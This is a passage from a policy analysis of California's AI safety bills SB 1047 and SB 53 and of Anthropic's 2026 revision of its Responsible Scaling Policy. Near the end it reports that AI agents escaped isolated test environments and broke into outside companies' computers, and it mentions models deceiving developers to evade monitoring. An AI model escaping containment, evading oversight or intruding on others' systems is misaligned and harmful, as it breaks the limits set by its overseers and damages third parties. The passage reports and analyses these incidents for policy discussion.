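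Because the cost threshold was based on spending on computing, the bill would have covered the well-funded newcomer that a revenue threshold exempts. But it applied only to models that exceeded both the computing and the cost thresholds. At $1 for every 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If that price halved, the same run would cost $50 million, and its developer would have no duties under the bill. A rival that trained cheaply enough could therefore have built a model as capable as A's without having to take as much care.

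The two sides also disagreed about whether a company could avoid the bill by leaving California. Wiener said the bill applied to every company doing business in the state, wherever it was based, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had argued that developers could avoid the bill by leaving, because its text required no connection with California and courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders. The final definition of a developer doesn't mention California either, so the courts might have had to settle the question. On Wiener's reading, a company could avoid the bill only by giving up its Californian customers, which would cost far more than moving an office.

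The bill could do little about rivals beyond the reach of American courts, and Andreessen Horowitz warned that Chinese companies were catching up.

### Who wanted equal duties

Most of the large developers opposed SB 1047, although companies that want to be more careful and are held back only by their rivals should welcome a law that binds everyone.

Anthropic came closest to supporting the bill. In July it offered its support if legislators amended the bill. It objected to "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement", in which officials tell developers what to do and can punish them before anything has gone wrong. It preferred to let companies choose their methods and hold them responsible for the results. By 21 August Amodei considered the bill about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. He wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain.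 The company still worried about court orders before any harm, whistleblower protections that people might abuse, and how the state would direct auditors. Brice reported that Anthropic declined to say outright whether it supported or opposed the final bill.

In his letter, Amodei made the clearest argument of any developer for a level playing field. He wrote that Anthropic invested heavily in safety and thought it important to "systematize and incentivize this attitude across the industry". He also warned that disclosure alone would let companies publish very weak plans. He didn't claim that Anthropic was losing customers because of its caution. Anthropic did have an interest in the outcome, since a developer that already pays for testing benefits when its rivals have to pay too. But it had also asked legislators to weaken the state's power to act before harm occurred, a power that would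 have been useful against a rival that was rushing.

In a letter to Wiener, also dated 21 August, OpenAI (2024) called for one set of federal rules in place of "a patchwork of state laws". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that federal agencies had the expertise on weapons and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. He also warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. A federal law could put American developers on more equal terms than a Californian one, but Kwon did not argue that competition put cautious developers at a disadvantage. He named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. As he described them, they would have backed a federal AI safety institute, widened access to research resources and paid for education, but would not have obliged a developer to hold back a dangerous model.

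Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized any particular provision, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. This was nearly right, since Kwon objected to the safety protocols and the Board of Frontier Models only because a state would oversee them. The companies' main disagreement was about Congress. Amodei agreed that in theory the federal government might be best placed to handle these risks, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, also criticized the company's position, pointing out that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported regulation before, according to The Decoder.

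Google, Meta and Microsoft each sent legislators long letters opposing the bill, according to the Los Angeles news site LAist, which summarized the industry's objection as a concern that the bill threatened open-source models and startups. The June newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) reports that Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, wrote that the bill would inadvertently undercut innovation without doing much about known risks. Her objection concerns whether the bill's safety benefits justified the harm to innovation, and it would apply even if every rival obeyed.

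Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also developing large models, supported the bill, though he said it was a tough call. According to Brice, Musk's reason was that the state should regulate AI like any other technology that may endanger the public. This is the usual argument for safety regulation, and it doesn't depend on competition among developers.

Wiener presented the bill as codifying promises that large developers had already made, but several of those developers opposed it. Their opposition may mean that competition was not what kept them from doing more. But a developer could want equal duties and still oppose this bill, either because it created a risk of lawsuits and damages that the promises did not, or because the developer expected Congress to write a better rule. The companies' letters aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

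Some of their employees disagreed with them. On 9 September about 120 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signatories, 37 of whom worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The signatories also included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. Signing against an employer's position takes some courage, so support inside those companies was probably wider than the 37 signatures, though the signatories were a tiny part of a workforce of many thousands.

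### Would it have burdened startups?

Investors made the opposite argument about competition, claiming that equal duties would favour large companies because small ones have fewer lawyers and less money to cover the cost. Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, wrote to Wiener on 2 August that large software companies had "armies of lawyers", while startups would have to pay outside firms.

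Wiener replied that the bill left most startups out. It applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model or $10 million on fine-tuning one, as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported. Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless", arguing that even young AI companies' training costs routinely exceeded it. As evidence, it cited startups that had raised well over $100 million from investors. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, and a startup can raise that much without spending it all on one training run.

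The firm also expected the thresholds to cover more companies over time, since the computing used in training was growing about fourfold a year. It counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The three models had used that much computing, or probably had, in their original training. The firm's argument about growth was better. If a company trained a model with 10^25 operations and its computing grew 4.1 times a year, it would pass 10^26 in about 20 months. It would still have had no duties until it spent more than $100 million on computing for one model, and a company with that much to spend can probably afford lawyers too.

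Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger case when it complained that anyone who modified a covered model might become subject to the law. Its letter predated the August amendments, whose $10 million minimum for fine-tuning resolved most of this problem. In a letter of 23 August, published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024), an industry coalition still complained of "untenable liability risks" and claimed that the bill's effects went far beyond the largest companies.

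Some of those effects would have been indirect, and Wiener's thresholds did not address them. Many startups build on open models, which anyone can download and change. SB 1047 would have required the developer of a large open model to consider what others might do with it, including removing its safeguards. A developer that found this risk too great could have kept the model private, and startups that depended on it would have had to find another. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce stressed this problem in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), arguing that open models let small businesses compete with larger ones. It also called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal work.

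Startups' losses under the bill would have depended on how many open models developers withheld, which nobody could measure in advance. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) warned that the bill could stifle innovation, and noted that more than 4,200 AI startups in California had raised money since 2020. But some startups, including Imbue, Magic.dev and Notion, supported the bill, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A few endorsements and a letter from investors don't show what most of the 4,200 wanted. Most of the largest developers fought the bill, so this case doesn't fit well with the suspicion that large developers seek regulation to burden smaller rivals.

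### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill mainly because it regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticized the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He did not base his veto on the bill's effect on startups or on the threat that companies would leave.

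Newsom had found a gap in the public's protection, because a small model trained on biological data could help someone make a weapon even if its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. But exempt small models rarely compete for the customers of a general-purpose model like A's, so closing the gap would have done little to reduce A's penalty for delaying.

His alternative, a threshold based on a system's actual risks, would also be hard to apply before training. A developer can estimate the size and cost of a training run in advance, but it learns what the model can do only by testing it, and SB 1047 imposed its first duties before training began. A rule based on risk would either start later or require tests from many more developers, including the startups that investors wanted to protect. The type of use is also a poor guide to the harms the bill covered, since a chatbot on an ordinary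 website could explain how to make a weapon just as well as one used in a laboratory.

Newsom wanted rules that could change with the technology. The bill would have partly allowed this, since the Government Operations Agency would have revised the computing thresholds every year from 2027. But the agency could not have extended the law to a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train.

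He also rejected some of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he called for "severe consequences for bad actors". He disagreed that the state had no role where national security was involved, which had been one of OpenAI's main arguments. He wrote that a California-only law might well be justified, especially if Congress did not act, but that it had to rest on evidence and science.

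Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). Newsom announced alongside the veto that several academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, would lead an analysis of the leading models' capabilities and risks.

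## SB 53 in 2025: a duty to publish safety rules and keep them

Wiener introduced Senate Bill 53 in January 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules, but it doesn't ban the release of a dangerous model. The state can fine a company that breaks its own rules.

### From "trust but verify" to a law without auditors

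The working group that Newsom set up after the veto published its final report on 17 June 2025. Fei-Fei Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Anthropic later named Cuéllar its chief global affairs officer. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the group's approach as "trust, but verify" and acknowledged that the report did not endorse any particular bill.

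The group wanted developers to disclose the risks of their models and the safeguards against them, as critics had once wanted tobacco companies to disclose what they knew about lung cancer. It also favoured accident reporting, protection for employees who raise concerns, and evaluation by outsiders. It advised against using company size to decide whether a law applies, because small companies can build influential and risky models, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

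SB 53 followed much of this advice. In July the Assembly's privacy committee added yearly outside audits, to begin in 2030 so that an auditing industry had time to grow. It also added a revenue threshold, despite the working group's warning, to spare small startups. By September legislators had dropped the audits and narrowed several other provisions. The committee's September analysis explained that they did so to address opponents' concerns. The main differences between the July version and the final law, along with an earlier maximum penalty, were these:

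| | Earlier in 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety rules | "specific detail" on each subject | a description of the company's approach |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| Outside audit | yearly from 2030 | none |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | published | confidential summaries for the state |
| Reportable loss of control | death, injury or financial damage | death or injury |
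| Contractors who report dangers | protected | not protected |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Casualties in a catastrophe | more than 100 | more than 50 |

Only the last change made the law stricter. Without the audits, "verify" means little more than relying on employees' reports and the state lawyers' own investigations.

### What developers have to do

The law has two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company whose revenue grew from $400 million to $5 billion in one year would therefore stay in the lower tier until the following January.

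Frontier developers of any size must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in the text that AGORA reproduces, the civil penalty applies only to large developers, so a strong newcomer with few sales would not face it for neglecting these duties. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions of frontier and large developers every year, but it can't make the changes itself, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency change its computing thresholds.

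A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. They include

- the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it then applies
- its use of outside evaluators
- how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

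The company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework, and must review it at least once a year. It may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from the published version if it describes what it removed and why.

When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card, the technical report that developers often publish with a new model. Smaller frontier developers need to state only details such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses.

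Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public can't request these reports. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies, so customers won't learn from it whose model caused an accident.

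Employees who work on the risk of such incidents cannot be fired for reporting a serious danger or any violation of the law. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

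The working group had pointed out that a company could violate its own safety policy when releasing a model without breaking any law, so an employee who reported it might not be protected. SB 53 partly fixes this by making it illegal for a company to break its published framework, so safety staff are legally protected if they report it. Because there are no auditors, these employees are probably the state's best chance of learning that a company skipped a test.

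### Each company writes its own rules

SB 53 requires every large developer to have safety rules, but it doesn't require the rules to be good. This is its main weakness as a remedy for the competitive disadvantage cautious developers face.

Suppose company A promises in its framework to withhold any model that gives real help with a biological weapon until a repaired version passes the same tests. Company B promises only that senior managers will consider the test results, the available safeguards and the benefits before each release. Their new models then fail the same test. A has to wait three months, while B's managers approve a filter and release their model on schedule. B publishes a summary of all this in its transparency report and has complied with the law, but A still loses its customers.

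A is also the only one that can easily break its promise. If it gives in to the pressure and releases early, it has violated SB 53 and may owe a fine. B would commit a similar violation only if it skipped the managers' meeting. A's lawyers may therefore recommend a framework more like B's. The law formally covers both companies but restrains only A, and the model of two companies in the section on game theory showed that such a rule can leave the careful company worse off than no rule.

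Under SB 1047, A's stricter rule could have counted against B in court after a disaster. SB 53 includes no such comparison, so A's delay doesn't affect whether B complied. According to Wiener's office, the law also creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

A large developer can also change its framework without anyone's permission. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for the justification. A could shorten its waiting period on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change and its justification four weeks later. Or it could include an escape clause in its framework from the start, so that using the clause would still comply with the framework.

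In 2024, Amodei warned that transparency alone would let companies declare "very weak" safety practices, but a year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which relied on transparency. The endorsement asked for future rules to require more detail about tests and safeguards. That detail would make weak practices easier to see, but companies could still keep them.

### What publication can do

Supporters can reply that publication makes it harder for a company to keep weak safety rules. A business customer choosing between A and B can compare their frameworks, and engineers can read them before accepting a job. If the frameworks show that four developers promise a certain test and a fifth doesn't, a legislator has a good argument for requiring it of all five.

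Publication also makes it harder for a company to cut back on safety quietly. Before SB 53, a company could stop running an expensive test and tell nobody. Now, if the test is in its published framework, the company must keep running it, publish a weaker framework with a reason, or break the law. SB 53 doesn't remove the competitive temptation to cut safety programmes, which was Anthropic's main worry.

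B's framework must still cover all ten subjects, and failing to publish a compliant document is a violation. B also may not mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. These rules should prevent a company from claiming tests it never ran, but they don't require it to run more.

Publication helps most when companies hide a danger, as the tobacco companies did. It helps less when a company discloses a danger and sells the product anyway, unless customers object. In the example of A and B, most customers want the newest model, and most of the people a biological weapon would kill are not customers.

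Reports on AI models are also hard to compare. The Assembly committee noted that existing reports vary so much in detail that readers may get the false impression that some models are safer than others. Without common tests, a company that tests thoroughly and reports every problem can look worse than one that tests little, and even customers who care about safety may choose the less careful company.

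### How much is a million dollars?

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. The $500 million revenue threshold gives a minimum size for any company that can be fined. A company exactly at that threshold earns

$500 million ÷ 365 = about $1.37 million a day

so it takes in the maximum fine in about 17 and a half hours. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would take in about $38,000 a minute and need only 26 minutes.

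This comparison makes the fine look weaker than it is, because the company would have earned nearly all of that day's revenue without breaking the law, and much of it goes on computing and salaries. The fine should be compared with the extra profit from the violation. Leaving a required summary out of a transparency report might save a few weeks of staff time. A $1 million fine could easily exceed that saving, and embarrassment would be a further deterrent.

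The fine is less likely to deter an early release. In the earlier example, releasing three months early was worth $600 million to B, or about $6.7 million a day, so B would recover the maximum fine in less than four hours. With a one-in-three chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $1.8 billion before delay became the cheaper choice. That would take more than 1,800 separate violations at the maximum rate. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, but a single release is unlikely to produce that many.

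The penalty may therefore be enough to make companies publish their documents, but it is far too small to make them keep an expensive promise. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it, and the law gives no one the power to block a release. The committee called the enforcement much more lenient than SB 1047's. But in principle the state can act earlier under SB 53, because its much smaller penalties, unlike SB 1047's, don't depend on harm or an imminent threat.

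### Who backed it and who didn't

Anthropic, the only leading developer among the bill's registered supporters, endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025 as a way to level the playing field. It said it already published a safety policy and detailed system cards, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. It also welcomed the bill's omission of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had been in SB 1047. The bill would therefore have required little change from Anthropic while preventing rivals from disclosing less. The endorsement is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a rule requiring costly delays, though its argument for SB 53 may still be right.

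OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. His letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), dated 11 August, didn't mention SB 53 by name. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and it had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models.

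Lehane's argument about expertise was reasonable, since federal evaluators can use classified information and a state can't. Companies also gain nothing from writing the same report twice. But he asked California to accept a signature or an agreement, and neither shows that the company keeps its commitments. A company could also agree to let federal staff test a model without having to publish a safety framework or follow one. The final law allows a narrower substitution. If a federal rule on incident reporting is about as strict as California's or stricter, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow that rule instead, but they must still meet the state law's other requirements.

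Lehane also warned that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if American rivals faced inconsistent rules. SB 53 gives foreign rivals little time to catch up, because it mostly requires developers to write and publish safety rules. His objection would be serious if the law made developers wait.

By August 2026 OpenAI described itself as a supporter of SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this a "surprising 180" and reported that the company had opposed the bill in 2024. That must refer to SB 1047, because SB 53 didn't exist until 2025. OpenAI can fairly claim to support the law now, but there is little sign that it campaigned for the bill before it passed. Its letter took no position, and the committee listed it on neither side. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive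 Order 'Outrageous'*, an account of a talk Wiener gave in February 2026, still referred to OpenAI's "concerns" about the law.

Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed SB 1047, but none of them is listed under its own name among SB 53's registered supporters or opponents. They may have found the new bill tolerable, since it mostly required things that large developers already did. They may also have preferred to let trade associations object for them. The list may be out of date, since the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the late amendments.

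The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. These last three argued that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's revenue, and quoted the working group's warning about small developers. Their objection to the law's coverage is sound, because a small company with a model as capable as A's can also take A's customers.

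The same three groups called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days for companies to correct a violation without punishment. Such a grace period seems fair for a missing document, but a company that had released a model without a promised test could also use the 60 days to run the test, pay no fine and keep the customers it had won in the meantime.

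Newsom signed the bill as a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

### The first year

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, so large developers had to decide which of their safety promises to put in the document the state could enforce. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework as the enforceable document and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

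SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking "its own frontier AI framework". If the developer puts more ambitious promises in a different document, breaking them isn't automatically a violation. It could still violate the law by misleading people about either document, since the ban on false statements covers everything it says about managing catastrophic risk. But it could openly abandon a voluntary promise without breaking the law. A company can therefore keep ambitious voluntary goals without being fined whenever it falls short, which may be better than having it delete them. However, its legally binding promises needn't be its most ambitious ones.

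The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, tracks how companies change and follow their safety policies. The group concluded in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies were writing largely inadequate standards for themselves, and that they tended to set aside their commitments when these conflicted with releasing a model. This is an advocacy group's judgement, and it depends partly on how the group reads disputed passages. Its best-known accusation depends heavily on the reading of a few words.

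#### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Altman said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was treating it as high-risk to be cautious. It listed safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities among its safeguards.

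Within days the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before the release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company said it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for a long time without supervision, Fortune reported. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report.

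OpenAI may well have meant this all along, and as the rule's author it has the best evidence of what it intended. But it also had a product to release when it published the clarification. OpenAI had to publish a modified framework with a justification within 30 days if the clarification changed the rule, but not if it only explained the rule. SB 53 doesn't specify whether an ambiguous promise should be read in the company's favor, so a developer has little reason to write clearly.

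The Midas Project couldn't take the dispute to court. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that private parties can't sue over a developer's failure to comply, though employees can sue over retaliation. The attorney general would have had to decide whether a fine of at most $1 million per violation justified a long argument with OpenAI's lawyers over the company's own policy. Still, if OpenAI hadn't published that policy, the group would have had no text to cite, and the company might never have had to explain how it interpreted the policy.

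That February, Wiener said it was too soon to judge a law that had been in force for a month. He also said legislators might bring back audits under California's next governor. An auditor could have asked OpenAI before the release how it interpreted the disputed passage.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

A more serious case followed in July. During a test, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and then broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least one of the models behind the agents was not public.

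Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode AI, one of SB 53's sponsors, thought OpenAI might have broken its framework again. He told Fortune that the model seemed to meet the framework's definition of "critical" cybersecurity capability, the level at which OpenAI had promised to put certain safeguards in place before continuing development. Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, read the framework the same way. Neither had access to OpenAI's internal tests.

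If they are right, the case shows SB 53 at its most demanding. As a disclosure law, it doesn't itself require a step as burdensome as stopping development until safeguards are ready. OpenAI chose to promise that, and the law made keeping the promise a duty. A rival whose framework said nothing about stopping would have no such duty.

It is less clear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and accounts of the attack mention neither. Under the July 2025 version of the bill, financial damage might have been enough. The attack could still have counted if the model deceived OpenAI to get around the company's monitoring in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe, but lawyers could dispute whether it did.

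In August, OpenAI itself asked California to fill part of this gap. It proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal controls. These duties would require developers to act, and they would apply to OpenAI's rivals too. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want them, because after the attack it had to improve its monitoring whatever other developers did.

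#### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on the violation of another statute, so SB 53 could still play a role. But CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* names only the two older laws as grounds for the suit.

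The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers dangerous, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Taking away those profits directly reduces the gain from haste, so the state doesn't have to guess how large a fine would outweigh it.

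Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its models during experiments, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI says it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet evaluated either account.

The suit also raises doubts about how much the state learns through SB 53. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and his office said the company still hadn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He cited 80 known incidents and claimed that the full extent of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not been transparent. SB 53, which is meant to make developers transparent, was then in its eleventh month. The confidential summaries it requires may have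 been too brief to help, or OpenAI may not have considered the incidents reportable.

OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The company has an interest in saying so, but other labs do have the problem. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its Claude models had escaped from tests and broken into three outside organizations. If a judge orders only OpenAI to suspend some of its testing until its monitoring improves, its rivals can keep testing and may win some of its customers. The order wouldn't require those rivals to improve their own monitoring, though they might do so to avoid being sued next.

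## Promises and pacts: why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise, made more than two years earlier, to stop building more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while others carried on. SB 53 had then been in force for less than eight weeks. Much of the debate about the penalty for caution concerns what companies would do if they could count on one another. Anthropic's withdrawal is an actual example of a company giving its rivals' likely conduct as a reason to drop an expensive commitment.

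### An exception that grew

Anthropic published the first version of its voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example, belonged at ASL-3 and needed stronger protection against theft and abuse. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" or delay a release whenever it could build a model but could not yet meet the safety requirements for that model's level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

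Anthropic reserved the right to loosen these rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not count other companies' models as part of the existing danger when judging how much danger its own model added. Otherwise, each company could have used the others' models to justify its own.

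The second version, of October 2024, broadened the exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI. In 13 months the company had gone from refusing to count rivals' models to treating them as grounds for an exception. In the wording it used in May 2025, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its stated reason was that it would then be adding only a little to the total risk. If it used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

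Escape clauses were part of the plan for such policies from the beginning. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggested one when it proposed in 2023 that developers adopt these policies. A developer could continue development if rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation, but it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea and later led Anthropic's revision, quotes the clause at length (Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

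An escape clause weakens A's promise, but it can also discourage B from rushing. In the payoff table from the section on game theory, B earns 8 by rushing only while A stays careful. If A will drop its safeguards as soon as B does, B's payoff soon falls to 3, less than the 6 it would have earned if both had stayed careful. This deters B only if B believes A will respond and B would prefer both companies to be careful. A also has to find out what B is doing, which is difficult when the tests and safeguards are inside B's offices.

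### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates the precautions that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry.

| If a model could... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones | make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
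| help expert teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes | extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |
| commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely | report on the model's abilities, its monitoring and the risk | make a strong argument that the model won't do so |
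| fit two years of AI progress into one | start ambitious security research, log all critical development work and publish findings for outside review | make a strong argument that neither top-tier states nor the developer's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations in the first and third rows, though it doesn't guarantee this. The gap is widest in the other two rows, where the precautions cost most. They include security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, which is roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. Anthropic had previously planned to reach that level itself.

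Anthropic changed the starting point for future protections but, as Williams and Freund point out, did not weaken any already in place. Under the old policy, it began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. Under the new one, it begins with milder safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. The old rule would have kept it careful until it had evidence that they were careless, whereas the new rule lets it go ahead until it has evidence that they are being careful.

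Anthropic makes its conditional promises in an appendix. If it has, or is about to have, a model of the kind in the last row, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has contained the risk or no longer believes it has a significant lead. This resembles the result in "Racing to the Precipice", in which a leader that knows everyone's capability takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary. It also promises a significant effort, though not necessarily a delay, to copy any rival's better safeguard that would be no more burdensome for Anthropic than for the rival.

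These promises depend on knowledge that Anthropic may never have. Karnofsky thinks it is very hard to learn about competitors' safeguards or the models they use only internally, and expects the appendix to do little good or harm. By July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4. It had made only four revisions in the 29 months before that. A rival relying on a conditional promise would have to keep checking that it was still in the policy.

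Anthropic replaced the pause pledge with two kinds of publication. The first, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists nonbinding goals that the company will grade itself on. The second is a Risk Report, published every three to six months, in which Anthropic must assess the danger from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic decides that the industry's models pose a high risk but goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe what it knows about those rivals and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

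### The reasons Anthropic gave

In the policy, Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused and the others did not, it argued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the more responsible ones could no longer do useful safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic thus changed its policy because it expected a penalty, and did not claim that keeping its promise had already lost it customers. The third step of the argument for a uniform law predicts this behaviour.

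The reasoning also depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would overtake it. That may be true, but the belief is convenient for the company. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observes that each lab might think itself more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going.

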